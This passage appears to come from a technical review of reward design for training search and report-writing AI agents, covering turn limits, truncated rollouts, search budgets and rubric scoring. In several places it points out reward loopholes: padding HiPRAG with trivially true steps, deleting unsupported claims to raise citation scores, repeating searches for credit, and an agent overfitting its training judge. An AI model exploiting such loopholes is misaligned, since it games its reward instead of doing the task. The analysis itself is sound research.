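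A judge avoids depending on luck in this way but makes its own mistakes. In a manual check of 200 rollouts, HiPRAG's judges were right about unnecessary searches 98.3% of the time and about missed searches 95.6% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with 4-billion-parameter models, those figures fell to 96.5% and 92.5%. The agent's accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 63.4%, but its error rate in memory steps rose from 38.1% to 42.4%. A judge that overlooks missed searches lets the agent stop too early, whereas misjudging an unnecessary search mostly affects efficiency.

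HiPRAG's reward has a loophole that even a perfect judge would not close, because the bonus depends on the share of good steps. If a correct rollout has one necessary and one unnecessary search, half its steps are good and it gets a bonus of 0.2. Adding two obviously true statements as memory steps would raise the share to three quarters and the bonus to 0.3 without reducing the number of searches.

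CARE-PO is less sensitive to errors in its budget. Of two rollouts with the same outcome and evidence, the one with fewer charged calls scores higher whatever the budget is, so a wrong budget only makes the pressure to use fewer calls too strong or too weak. The larger limitation is that someone must already have solved the question. Ye and colleagues began with about 64,000 recorded successes, and only 1,825 passed their checks. One check required the recording to contain at least twice as many calls as the budget, which excludes questions that required a long search.

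CARE-PO's training used 300 of these questions, all with budgets of three, four or five calls. Near the budget, the penalty for a call is therefore at most 1.7 times as large on one question as on another, a smaller difference than the effort tag makes. CARE-PO's results support using a fixed target and giving credit for evidence, but they hardly test whether an agent can learn that one question needs three searches and another needs thirty.

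## How does the turn limit shape what an agent learns to explore?

An agent can learn that a question needs thirty searches only if training allows that many. Most training recipes stop a rollout after a fixed number of turns to limit costs. The limit isn't part of the reward formula, but it acts much like a penalty on searching because it determines which rollouts can earn a reward.

### The limit as a hidden charge

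Suppose a rollout makes n searches and then uses one more turn to answer. With a limit of T turns, it earns

R = r · [n + 1 ≤ T]

where r is the outcome reward and the bracket equals 1 if the rollout fits within the limit and 0 otherwise. OTC-PO's charge multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks gradually as the agent searches more. Here the factor stays at 1 until the limit and then drops to 0. Under Search-R1's limit of four, three searches are free and a fourth costs the entire reward.

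On a hard question, the chance of a right answer might rise with the number of searches like this:

| Searches before answering | Chance of a right answer | Average reward, limit of 4 turns | Average reward, limit of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |

With the shorter limit, the agent's best option is to answer after three searches, even though its answer will probably be wrong. It would usually answer correctly after six searches, but no training rollout gets that far, so the agent cannot learn this.

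When the turn limit is too tight for an agent to research a question properly, the agent can earn a reward only through a lucky guess. Missing Wikipedia documents caused the same problem in Zhao and colleagues' study.

Raising the turn limit lets an agent search more, but whether it has a reason to do so still depends on the questions and the rest of the reward.

### Three ways to treat a rollout that runs out of turns

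A designer also has to decide what to do with a rollout that reaches the limit without answering. The usual options are to score it as a failure, leave it out of the update, or make the model answer with what it has found so far.

In the example group, a limit of four turns affects only rollout C. In that rollout, the agent searches three times and then requests a fourth search, which would leave no turn for an answer. The advantages of all four rollouts depend on how the designer treats C.

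| Treatment of C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as a failure | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave it out of the group | −0.71 | +1.41 | none | −0.71 |
| Force an answer, which is right | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Force an answer, which is wrong | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Scoring C as a failure is the simplest option, since a rollout without an answer gets no reward anyway. But the update then discourages all of C's searches, even though the first two may have found everything it needed. In *AdaTurn*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize this treatment in DeepEyes, an earlier agent that answers questions about images by inspecting parts of them. They argue that it discourages long exploration and ties the agent to the turn limit used in training.

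How much harm this does probably depends on how tight the limit is. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also scores agents 0 if they loop until they run out of turns. Its agents operate apps by writing code and do not search the web. After a pilot run, the team set the limit at 50 turns so that successful attempts at the hardest tasks would fit. A rollout that reaches such a generous limit is more likely to be stuck than close to an answer. The team excludes rollouts ended by a server fault, since these don't reflect the agent's behavior.

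Kimi-Researcher's training also seems to treat over-long rollouts as failures. According to an unsigned report on Moonshot AI's Kimi site, the training's format reward penalizes rollouts that exceed the context or iteration limit, but the report doesn't give the size of the penalty. The report may be unreliable, because it dates the plans to release the model to mid-2024, a year before the company announced Kimi-Researcher. If the report is right about the penalty, Moonshot AI does discourage long failures, which its discount does not affect.

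### Softer penalties near the limit

A hard limit treats two nearly identical rollouts very differently if one finishes just in time and the other just misses. *WebSeer* (2025), which trains search agents to reflect on their own work, softens this with a penalty on the length of the output:

penalty = (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length)

The penalty is 0 below the safe length and 1 above the maximum. With a safe length of 8,000 tokens and a maximum of 10,000, an output of 8,200 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 9,000 loses 0.5. A correct answer that exceeds the maximum has no net reward, because the answer reward is at most 1. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so when every rollout on a question fails, it favors the shorter ones, as an unconditional penalty per search does.

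*Long-MDR* (2026), a training recipe for research agents that work with images as well as text, uses two penalties. The first applies when the agent uses up its text allowance for a turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer. The second applies to unsuccessful rollouts that stop after very few tool calls. This second penalty encourages the agent to keep trying, which a turn limit can't do.

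The total reward in *Long-MDR* can't fall below zero, so a completely wrong answer with no bonus earns 0 whether or not the agent gave up early. The penalty for giving up therefore affects only rollouts that have some reward to lose, such as those with partly correct answers. This avoids the usual problem of all-failed groups on hard questions, but it also means the agent learns nothing from rollouts where it gave up early and was entirely wrong.

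### Leaving cut-off rollouts out of the update

Mini-o3, a visual search agent that looks for small details in large images, takes the second option. Its training masks rollouts that run out of turns, so they neither reinforce nor discourage the agent's behavior. The agent can therefore explore at length without a penalty for failing to finish.

This also means that training never teaches the agent what to do when it is nearly out of turns. When Liang and colleagues cut Mini-o3's limit during testing from 32 turns to 4, its accuracy on the hard part of the VisualProbe test set fell from 48.0% to 26.5%. They attribute the drop to what they call catastrophic truncation, in which the agent keeps asking for tools until the software ends the rollout without an answer.

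Another weakness of masking is that it doesn't penalize a search agent for repeating the same query until it reaches the limit. Nguyen and colleagues' agent degenerated into this kind of repetition, and a training method that ignored such rollouts would have had no direct way to correct it.

### Forcing an answer

AdaTurn, also a visual search agent, lets the model learn from rollouts that reach the turn limit. When the agent requests a tool on its last turn, the software rolls back to the point before the request and adds an instruction that the tool budget is gone and the model must give its best answer. Training then scores that answer like any other and applies the result to the whole rollout.

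| Agent | Hard questions, 4 turns | Hard questions, 32 turns | Medium questions, 4 turns | Medium questions, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 26.5% | 48.0% | 36.7% | 50.4% |
| AdaTurn | 39.0% | 48.1% | 47.6% | 51.0% |

AdaTurn did much better with 4 turns and about the same with 32, so learning to answer in time did not stop it from using a longer limit. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with two newer models. The larger one scored 45.9% on the hard questions with 4 turns, compared with 24.9% for Mini-o3's method on the same model.

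Training on forced answers explains at most part of these gains. AdaTurn also tells the agent its limit at the start and varies that limit during training. In use, the software forces AdaTurn to answer at the last turn, while a cut-off Mini-o3 rollout has no answer to score. Some of the gap might disappear if Mini-o3 received the same instruction, without any new training.

An ablation shows that the agent benefits from learning more than the last step. When the team trained it only on the forced answer and not on the searching before it, the agent did worse than with the full method, and fell even further short of a version that masked only the earlier turns. To answer well under a tight limit, an agent presumably also has to search the most promising places first.

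A text search agent that is forced to answer may recall or guess the right answer after three searches that found nothing. The update would then reinforce those searches along with the answer. This risk is smaller in visual search. Forcing an answer is safest where a partial search usually gives the model some useful evidence.

### Crossing training limits with test limits

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the limit affects search agents. They trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, then tested every agent at all four limits. They did this with Search-R1's outcome reward and with the three methods that also credit individual steps. The table shows results for agents tested at the same limit they were trained with, averaged over five question sets, with the number of search turns in parentheses.

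| Limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% (1.72) | 47.2% (1.62) | 49.1% (3.00) |
| 8 | 44.3% (4.00) | 43.4% (1.42) | 45.2% (2.70) |
| 16 | 37.9% (2.51) | 45.0% (1.55) | 42.2% (2.96) |
| 32 | 43.3% (5.40) | 42.3% (1.41) | 44.9% (2.16) |

Three of the four methods scored about 5 points higher with a limit of 4 turns than with a limit of 32. The fourth, Tree-GRPO, stayed at around 44% whatever the limit.

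However, performance did not decline steadily as the limit increased. The weakest Search-R1 agent had a limit of 16, and GiGPO did better at 16 than at 8. Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of this unevenness.

The GiGPO results also show that too much searching can't fully explain the losses in accuracy. The agent with the longest limit searched less than the one with the shortest, but it was still 4.9 points less accurate. The problem must have arisen during training, when rollouts could run long. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training over long horizons.

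Changing the limit only at test time had a lopsided effect, which is clearest for Search-R1.

| Training limit | Tested with 4 | Tested with 8 | Tested with 16 | Tested with 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 21.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| 16 | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| 32 | 22.1% | 39.1% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

Giving an agent more turns than it had in training barely helped. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 0.3 points, although its detailed results include a gain of 0.5 for the Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 8 turns. The agents mostly kept the habits they had learned. The IGPO agent trained with a limit of 4 averaged 3.00 search turns at that limit, and still averaged 3.00 when allowed 32.

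The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 8 turns lost more than half its accuracy when tested with a limit of 4. It averaged 2.96 search turns in that test, and none of the Search-R1, GiGPO or IGPO agents averaged more than 3.00 under the same limit, which suggests that the answer takes up the last turn. If so, this agent was still searching when most of its rollouts ended, the same failure Liang and colleagues found in visual search. GiGPO's agents lost little accuracy because they rarely came near the limit.

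### Why the questions matter

Zhao and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the lack of benefit from longer limits. Almost all of their questions can be solved within eight searches, so longer limits could add little. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), a study of long searches, similarly notes that most earlier search tasks need at most a few retrieval steps.

On questions that need far fewer than 32 turns, a limit of 32 gives the agent more ways to go wrong without making any more questions solvable. The result is therefore good evidence against setting the limit far above what the questions need, but it isn't evidence of how an agent would do with a short limit on questions that take 20 searches.

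The cap on response length may also have weakened the comparison. Zhao and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens and say they varied one factor at a time, which suggests the cap stayed fixed as the turn limit changed. If the cap covers the whole rollout, a rollout of 32 turns would average only 128 tokens per turn. Agents with the longest turn limits could then have run out of tokens before using all their turns.

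### Where longer rollouts have helped

Limited context was also the main obstacle for Kimi-Researcher. Moonshot AI found that an agent that keeps everything it reads can overflow its context within 10 iterations. Raising the turn limit from 10 to 50 would make no difference to such an agent. The company's memory system lets a rollout run for more than 50 iterations.

In Moonshot AI's ablation, the model with this system took 30% more iterations, and the company attributes the model's better results to the extra information it gathered. That is plausible for tasks that can't be solved without tools, but the system may also have helped by leaving fewer irrelevant documents in the context, which could improve the agent's reasoning even if it took no extra steps. Moonshot AI gives no scores for the ablation, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

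Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue for long-horizon search in *Beyond Ten Turns*. Their method, ASearcher, relies on large-scale asynchronous reinforcement learning. In synchronous training, the model cannot update until the slowest rollout in a batch has finished, so a few very long searches can leave most of the hardware idle. Asynchronous training lets other work continue while those searches finish. Without something like this, a designer may choose a short turn limit to avoid idle hardware, even when the questions need a longer one.

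*Explore More, Drift Less* provides the most detailed results for long rollouts with an outcome reward. Its main test is AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing and running Python code over dozens of turns. The reward is 1 if the finished task passes every check and 0 otherwise. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 tasks, then tested it with twice the turn limit and nearly twice the context.

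| Model | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.8% | 32.4% |
| Trained with 50 turns | 79.5% | 83.2% |

Here an agent did improve, by 3.7 points, when it had more turns than in training. The gain came mostly from the hardest tasks and from apps it had not seen before. Since the context grew along with the turn limit, the result doesn't show which mattered. Training helped far more than the extra turns and context, since the untrained model with 100 turns still scored 47 points below the trained one with 50.

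With a training limit of 80 turns, the same recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a software repair test from 31.3% to 47.9%. A higher limit at test time added another 2.3 points. For this task, the team gave rollouts a reward of −0.2 if they ended without a usable repair and 0 if the repair was wrong. That gives the agent a reason to submit something before it runs out of turns. In a search agent, the same rule would encourage a last-minute guess.

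These results show that training with only an outcome reward can work over long rollouts, but not that a long training limit is better than a short one, because the team, unlike Zhao and colleagues, did not test different combinations of training and test limits.

### Training stability over long rollouts

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. An AppWorld task may take dozens of turns, so a limit of 4 would make success almost impossible, while most of Zhao and colleagues' questions need only a few searches. But longer limits actually made the agents in their study worse, possibly because of how they were trained.

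Long rollouts succeed less often because there are more steps at which something can go wrong. If each step goes well 95% of the time, a rollout of 3 steps succeeds 86% of the time and one of 30 steps only 21%. That can leave fewer groups with both successes and failures to learn from. With a success rate of p and n rollouts per group, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives the chance of such a mixed group as

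P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5% success rate, only 34% of groups of 8 rollouts are useful, compared with 81% of groups of 32. In a small group, one lucky rollout can also dominate what the model learns from a question. A single success among 8 rollouts gets an advantage of about +2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4.

The paper measured the cost of several common shortcuts by retraining the AppWorld agent with one setting changed at a time.

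| Change | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of rollouts instead of one | −17.4 points |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | −7.0 points |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 points |
| Partial credit instead of all or nothing | −1.8 points |

The two most damaging changes match Zhao and colleagues' settings. They sampled 8 rollouts per question and split each batch of 32 questions into two updates, so the second update used rollouts generated by the model before the first update. Their published objective also has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

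Stale rollouts seem to matter for search agents too. When Zhao and colleagues raised the batch from 32 to 512 questions but kept the size of each update the same, accuracy for Qwen3-8B with the Search-R1 method fell from 49.5% to 43.1%. That test used the 4-turn limit, where the default settings had worked well. The same settings might cause more trouble at 32 turns, where a few long rollouts can dominate an update.

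This is only a possible explanation, because the AppWorld figures come from one run per setting, on a task without web search, and the runs with 8 rollouts also had less data overall. A fairer test would be to train search agents with large groups and a single update per batch, on questions that need anywhere from 2 to 30 searches, and then cross the turn limits as Zhao and colleagues did.

Chen and colleagues' IterResearch agent ran well past its training limit on BrowseComp, which suggests that a search agent can exceed that limit when the questions require it.

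### Training with a limit that varies

Users of search agents differ in how long they want to wait, so a single limit in training will be wrong for many of them. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind AutoSearch) trains one agent to work within any limit the user sets. Its method, AnySearch, counts searches rather than turns. When the budget runs out, the agent can't search again but can still reason and answer, so it always has a chance to finish.

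In the first of two training phases, the budget falls steadily from five searches to one, with the same number of training steps at each level. Before every turn, the agent receives a count of the searches it has used and the searches remaining. The prompt also instructs it to consider whether it already has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. This phase is meant to teach the agent how to search while it has several searches available, and then to judge when a search is needed as the limit tightens.

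In the second phase, the agent learns only its total budget and has to keep count by itself, as it will in use. Training now chooses budgets at random but favors those where the agent does worst. Leaving aside a small smoothing constant, the chance of choosing budget b is

P(b) = (1 − λ) · gap(b) / (sum of all gaps) + λ / 5

where gap(b) is how far accuracy at that budget falls below the agent's best, and λ guarantees every budget a minimum share. Suppose λ is 0.2 and accuracy is 30%, 36%, 40%, 42% and 42% for budgets of one to five searches. A budget of one then comes up 52% of the time, while budgets of four and five come up 4% of the time each.

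This rule treats a budget that is too small the same as one the agent uses badly. One search is often not enough to answer a two-hop question, however well the agent uses it. Training may therefore spend much of its time on small budgets, where there is little to gain.

AnySearch also gives correct answers a bonus for leaving part of the budget unused. The bonus is larger on questions that most rollouts in the group get right, so the agent has less reason to save searches on hard questions. In an ablation with a 4-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy was 37.5% with the bonus adjusted this way, 35.4% with the bonus always at full strength, and 34.8% without it. The paper's figures for correct answers per search imply about 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without it. Both are low for questions that usually require combining two facts.

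With a budget of five searches, AnySearch averaged 43.1% over seven question sets on a 7-billion-parameter model, versus 39.7% for Search-R1 and 40.3% for StepSearch. Sun and colleagues also tested budgets of up to eight searches, more than the agent was allowed in training. On Bamboogle, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while Search-R1 leveled off at around 37%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the rise amounts to two or three more correct answers and is weak evidence that the agent learned to use larger budgets.

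*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), which trains agents to use websites, does the opposite and raises the turn limit during training. Short rollouts suit a model that is still learning the basics because they take little compute and leave less room for early mistakes to pile up. But the agent may get used to stopping early before the limit rises. AnySearch avoids this risk by starting with its longest rollouts, though that is when the model is least able to use them. This wastes little compute with at most five searches, but could waste a lot with a limit of 50.

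AdaTurn draws a limit of 4 to 12 turns at random for each training task instead of following a fixed order. The same question can appear with a tight limit and a loose one, so the agent has to adjust to the limit it is given. Mixing limits makes some rollouts much longer than others, which can leave some machines idle while others finish the longest rollouts. Liang and colleagues assign the tasks with the highest limits first, each to the machine with the least work so far, which made rollouts 1.34 times as fast on average.

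## Do these findings hold for long research reports?

Most of the agents so far learned from short answers that a program or judge could mark right or wrong. A research report may run to 2,000 words, with no reference answer to compare it with. Developers therefore score reports with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. A judge model grades the report on each criterion, and the score is the weighted average

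s = (w₁g₁ + … + w_K·g_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where g is the grade on a criterion, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a report-writing agent on rubrics that average seven criteria, each with a grade from 0 to 4 that they divide by 4.

### Discounts and charges on a graded score

Several of the safer rules in earlier sections apply only to right answers, but a report has no final answer to check. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives search agents extra rubric credit for well-supported reasoning only when the final answer is correct. Without this condition, some wrong rollouts got positive advantages in groups with few right answers.

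A designer could treat every report that reaches some threshold score as correct and penalize searches only in those reports, but then a better report can receive a lower reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and each search reduces the reward of reports that reach it by 5% of their score. After six searches, a report that scores 0.59 receives 0.59, while one that scores 0.61 receives 0.61 · 0.7 = 0.43. Setting the reward to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, before the penalty, fixes this problem but ignores every other difference between reports.

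The alternative is to scale the discount with the score. If the report would score s now and s′ after one more search, stopping earns s and searching earns γs′, so the search pays only if

s′ > s/γ

The stopping rule is the same as for right-or-wrong answers, except that the score replaces the chance of being right. With γ = 0.95, a report scoring 0.60 must reach about 0.63 to justify continuing. On a rubric with seven equally weighted criteria, raising one grade by one step adds 0.036, which is just enough. A report scoring 0.70 would need to gain 0.037, so the same improvement would not be enough. With γ = 0.995, a report scoring 0.60 needs to gain only 0.003.

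When scores are graded, multiplying them by a search penalty can also rank a better report below a worse one. Under OTC-PO with a target of two searches, a report that scores 0.80 after six searches gets a reward of 0.57, while one that scores 0.60 after two searches gets the full 0.60. OTC-PO and CARE-PO also depend on classifying rollouts as correct or incorrect, so neither can be applied to reports without a score threshold for correctness.

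Graded scores have the advantage that exact ties are less common, so a tiny search penalty is less often the only difference within a group. But when four reports are about equally good, their scores may differ mostly because of noise from the judge, and GRPO magnifies that noise along with the penalty.

### What the rubric already pays for

A rubric that rewards coverage encourages breadth without a search bonus. A search that finds material for a criterion the report had missed entirely can raise the score by a seventh of a point, from 0.60 to 0.74. A search that only confirms what the report already contains adds nothing to the score, unless the grade depends on whether claims are supported.

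Suppose the model can write something plausible on five of the seven criteria from memory. If the judge doesn't check whether claims are supported, the report scores 0.71 without a search. Checking those five points would take time and leave the score unchanged, so any discount or penalty would favor stopping.

Vague criteria make this worse. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can satisfy them with superficial mentions or invented facts. Only 22% of the criteria that a language model wrote from the question alone specified what the report should contain, compared with 56% when it first searched for relevant documents.

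Even specific criteria miss errors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible falsehoods. Their rubrics, built from documents on each part of the topic, failed to score the original above the corrupted version in 6.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% for rubrics based on a single search. Rubrics would presumably miss a single false claim more often than several, so a search that corrects one mistake may often go unrewarded.

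Both teams therefore add a citation reward. A judge rates how well the cited passages support each claim and whether they are relevant, and the reward combines the two ratings. A factual claim without a citation scores 0, while a sentence that needs no citation scores 1.

This gives the agent a reason to find sources, but the agent can also raise its score by writing less. Suppose a report makes ten factual claims, six with full support and four with no citation. The average is 0.6. Finding sources for two more claims raises it to 0.8, but deleting all four unsupported claims raises it to 1. The rubric discourages deletion only if the deleted claims counted toward one of its criteria. Shao and colleagues mention another shortcut, copying retrieved passages word for word. Their rubrics change during training, partly so that new criteria can penalize tricks like this.

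### DeepDiver's longer answers

Shi and colleagues tested whether DeepDiver's training on short answers carries over to long-form writing. They used ProxyQA, which pairs broad questions with specific sub-questions, and compared the Qwen version of DeepDiver with the model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Accuracy | Search rounds | Queries | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 23.25% | 1.76 | 7.39 | 590 |
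| DeepDiver | 32.72% | 2.27 | 10.54 | 1,972 |

Shi and colleagues attribute DeepDiver's more comprehensive answers to its more intensive searching. But DeepDiver sent only 43% more queries, while its answers were more than three times as long. If the score depends on how many sub-questions an answer covers, a longer answer has an advantage even with the same evidence.

The two models' training also differed in more than the search bonus. To isolate the effect of searching, Shi and colleagues would have had to limit DeepDiver to about seven queries or hold both models to the same length. The test does show that reinforcement learning on short answers doesn't necessarily make an agent worse at writing long ones.

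Other agents trained on short answers do badly on reports. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 points across Shao and colleagues' four report benchmarks, while a Qwen3-8B model that only read the results of one search averaged 36.5. The two use different base models, so training on short answers may explain only part of the gap.

### How DR Tulu searched

Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an agent with 8 billion parameters, directly on long-form questions. It first imitated about 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then went through 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward combined the rubric score with smaller rewards for citations, format and searching. The search reward was

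R_search = min(N/3, 1)

where N is the number of searches. The format reward also included a flat bonus for sending at least one valid query.

This bonus may have had little effect for most of training. The agent averaged three to four tool calls per rollout, so many rollouts probably reached the cap. Once every rollout on a question reaches the cap, the bonus no longer affects the update. But some of those calls opened web pages instead of searching, so the average doesn't show how many rollouts earned the full bonus.

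The number of calls fell early in reinforcement learning, then rose slowly, and declined again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent first dropped unsuccessful habits from the imitation stage and later learned to stay within its limits on calls and length. (The paper gives the limit on calls as 5 in one place and 10 in another.)

More searching did not reliably produce better reports. An agent trained without the imitation stage made far more tool calls and earned a higher training reward, but it scored much lower on the benchmarks. The training judge differed from the benchmark judges, so the agent may have learned to write reports that score well with the training judge but not with the others.

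Shao and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls at test time, from 1 to 15. Scores usually leveled off at around five calls. As in Zhao and colleagues' tests of turn limits, the plateau may reflect habits the agent learned in training more than the number of calls a report requires.

A comparison of DR Tulu with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters, also suggests that a few well-chosen tool calls can be enough. On ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature, DR Tulu made 4.3 calls per question and scored 92.4 for rubric coverage, while Tongyi DeepResearch made 23.0 calls and scored 89.5. But DR Tulu had a tool that returns paragraphs from scientific papers, which suits these questions particularly well.

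The team did run an ablation of the citation reward. They continued training the step 650 model to step 1,300 with and without it. The average score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, so it seemed unnecessary at that stage. In the main run, they had switched it off after step 650 because it was slowing training and no longer helped. They restored it at step 3,350 because citation quality had fallen. The ablation may have been too short to show the decline that the reward was preventing.

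### A larger bonus with a higher cap

Zhu, Wei and colleagues adapted this reward for their own 8-billion-parameter agent:

R = 0.5 · R_rubric + 0.2 · R_format + 0.2 · R_cite + 0.1 · min(N/6, 1)

Here N counts page visits as well as searches. Each of the first six calls adds about 0.017 to the reward. Improving one of seven equally weighted criteria by one grade adds 0.018, so a useless call adds almost as much reward as a small improvement to the report. Six useless calls add as much reward as raising the rubric score by 0.2.

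The cap keeps this from growing further, although the agent may use up to 20 tool turns. After reinforcement learning, the agent's average score over three report benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 68.3. That doesn't show whether the search bonus helped, because the rubric, citation and format rewards were active too. The team's comparison of ways of writing rubrics doesn't show it either, because they kept the mix of rewards the same.

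### Paying for new evidence

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards what a search contributes. After the agent opens a page, a judge compares the page with the evidence already found for each criterion and gives credit only for new support. The search that led to the page shares in this credit. Training compares each step's credit with the average over all research steps in the group and adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the report's score.

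Suppose rollouts B and C had written equally good reports. In each rollout, the first search earned a credit of 2 and the second a credit of 1, while C's other four searches found nothing new and earned no credit. The average credit over all eight searches is 0.75, and the standard deviation is 0.83. The first searches get an advantage of +1.51, the second ones +0.30, and each of C's last four −0.90. The method therefore penalizes redundant searches without a fixed penalty per search, but it also penalizes a sensible search that happens to find nothing.

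With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, this method averaged 61.7 over four report benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for ordinary GRPO, and scored higher on all four. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding individual searches can improve reports, but it doesn't separate the benefit of encouraging useful searches from that of discouraging useless ones.

The method also has a possible loophole. A search can earn credit for the short extract in the search results even if the agent doesn't open a page. The judge doesn't compare these extracts with earlier evidence, so an agent could earn credit again by repeating a search. Nothing suggests that the trained agent did this.

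*Search2Skill* (2026) shows a risk of rewarding good searches without checking whether they are necessary. It used separate rewards for searching only when necessary, for search quality and for the skills the model wrote down afterward. Without the reward for searching only when necessary, the model searched on 96.6% of questions instead of 65.9%, and average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Without any of the three rewards, it searched on only 57.8%, so the other two probably drove the increase. These were questions in mathematics, history and law, not report-writing tasks.

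### The experiment that is missing

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a search bonus or penalty on a report-writing agent, and there may be no published test that does. One obstacle is the computing required. Shao and colleagues write that they did not have the computing budget to test every combination of their smaller rewards.

A useful experiment would start from one imitation-trained agent and train three versions with the same questions, rubrics and turn limit. One would have no reward or penalty for searching, one a capped search bonus, and one a search penalty that scales with the report's score. The cap should be well above the agent's usual number of searches, or the bonus will soon be the same for every rollout. Training each version with and without a citation reward would test whether a search penalty does more harm when unsupported claims don't lower the reward.

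The team would need to record queries, page visits and report length, and use a different judge for the final test. Human readers should also check a sample of claims against their sources, since a rubric can miss false claims. Comparing reports of similar length would avoid the main problem with the DeepDiver result.

With three random seeds for each of the six versions, this would take 18 training runs. Zhu, Wei and colleagues' agent made most of its gains in the first 75 steps, which took about 400 GPU hours. Eighteen runs of that length would take about 7,200 GPU hours, compared with roughly 27,000 on faster chips for DR Tulu's final run.
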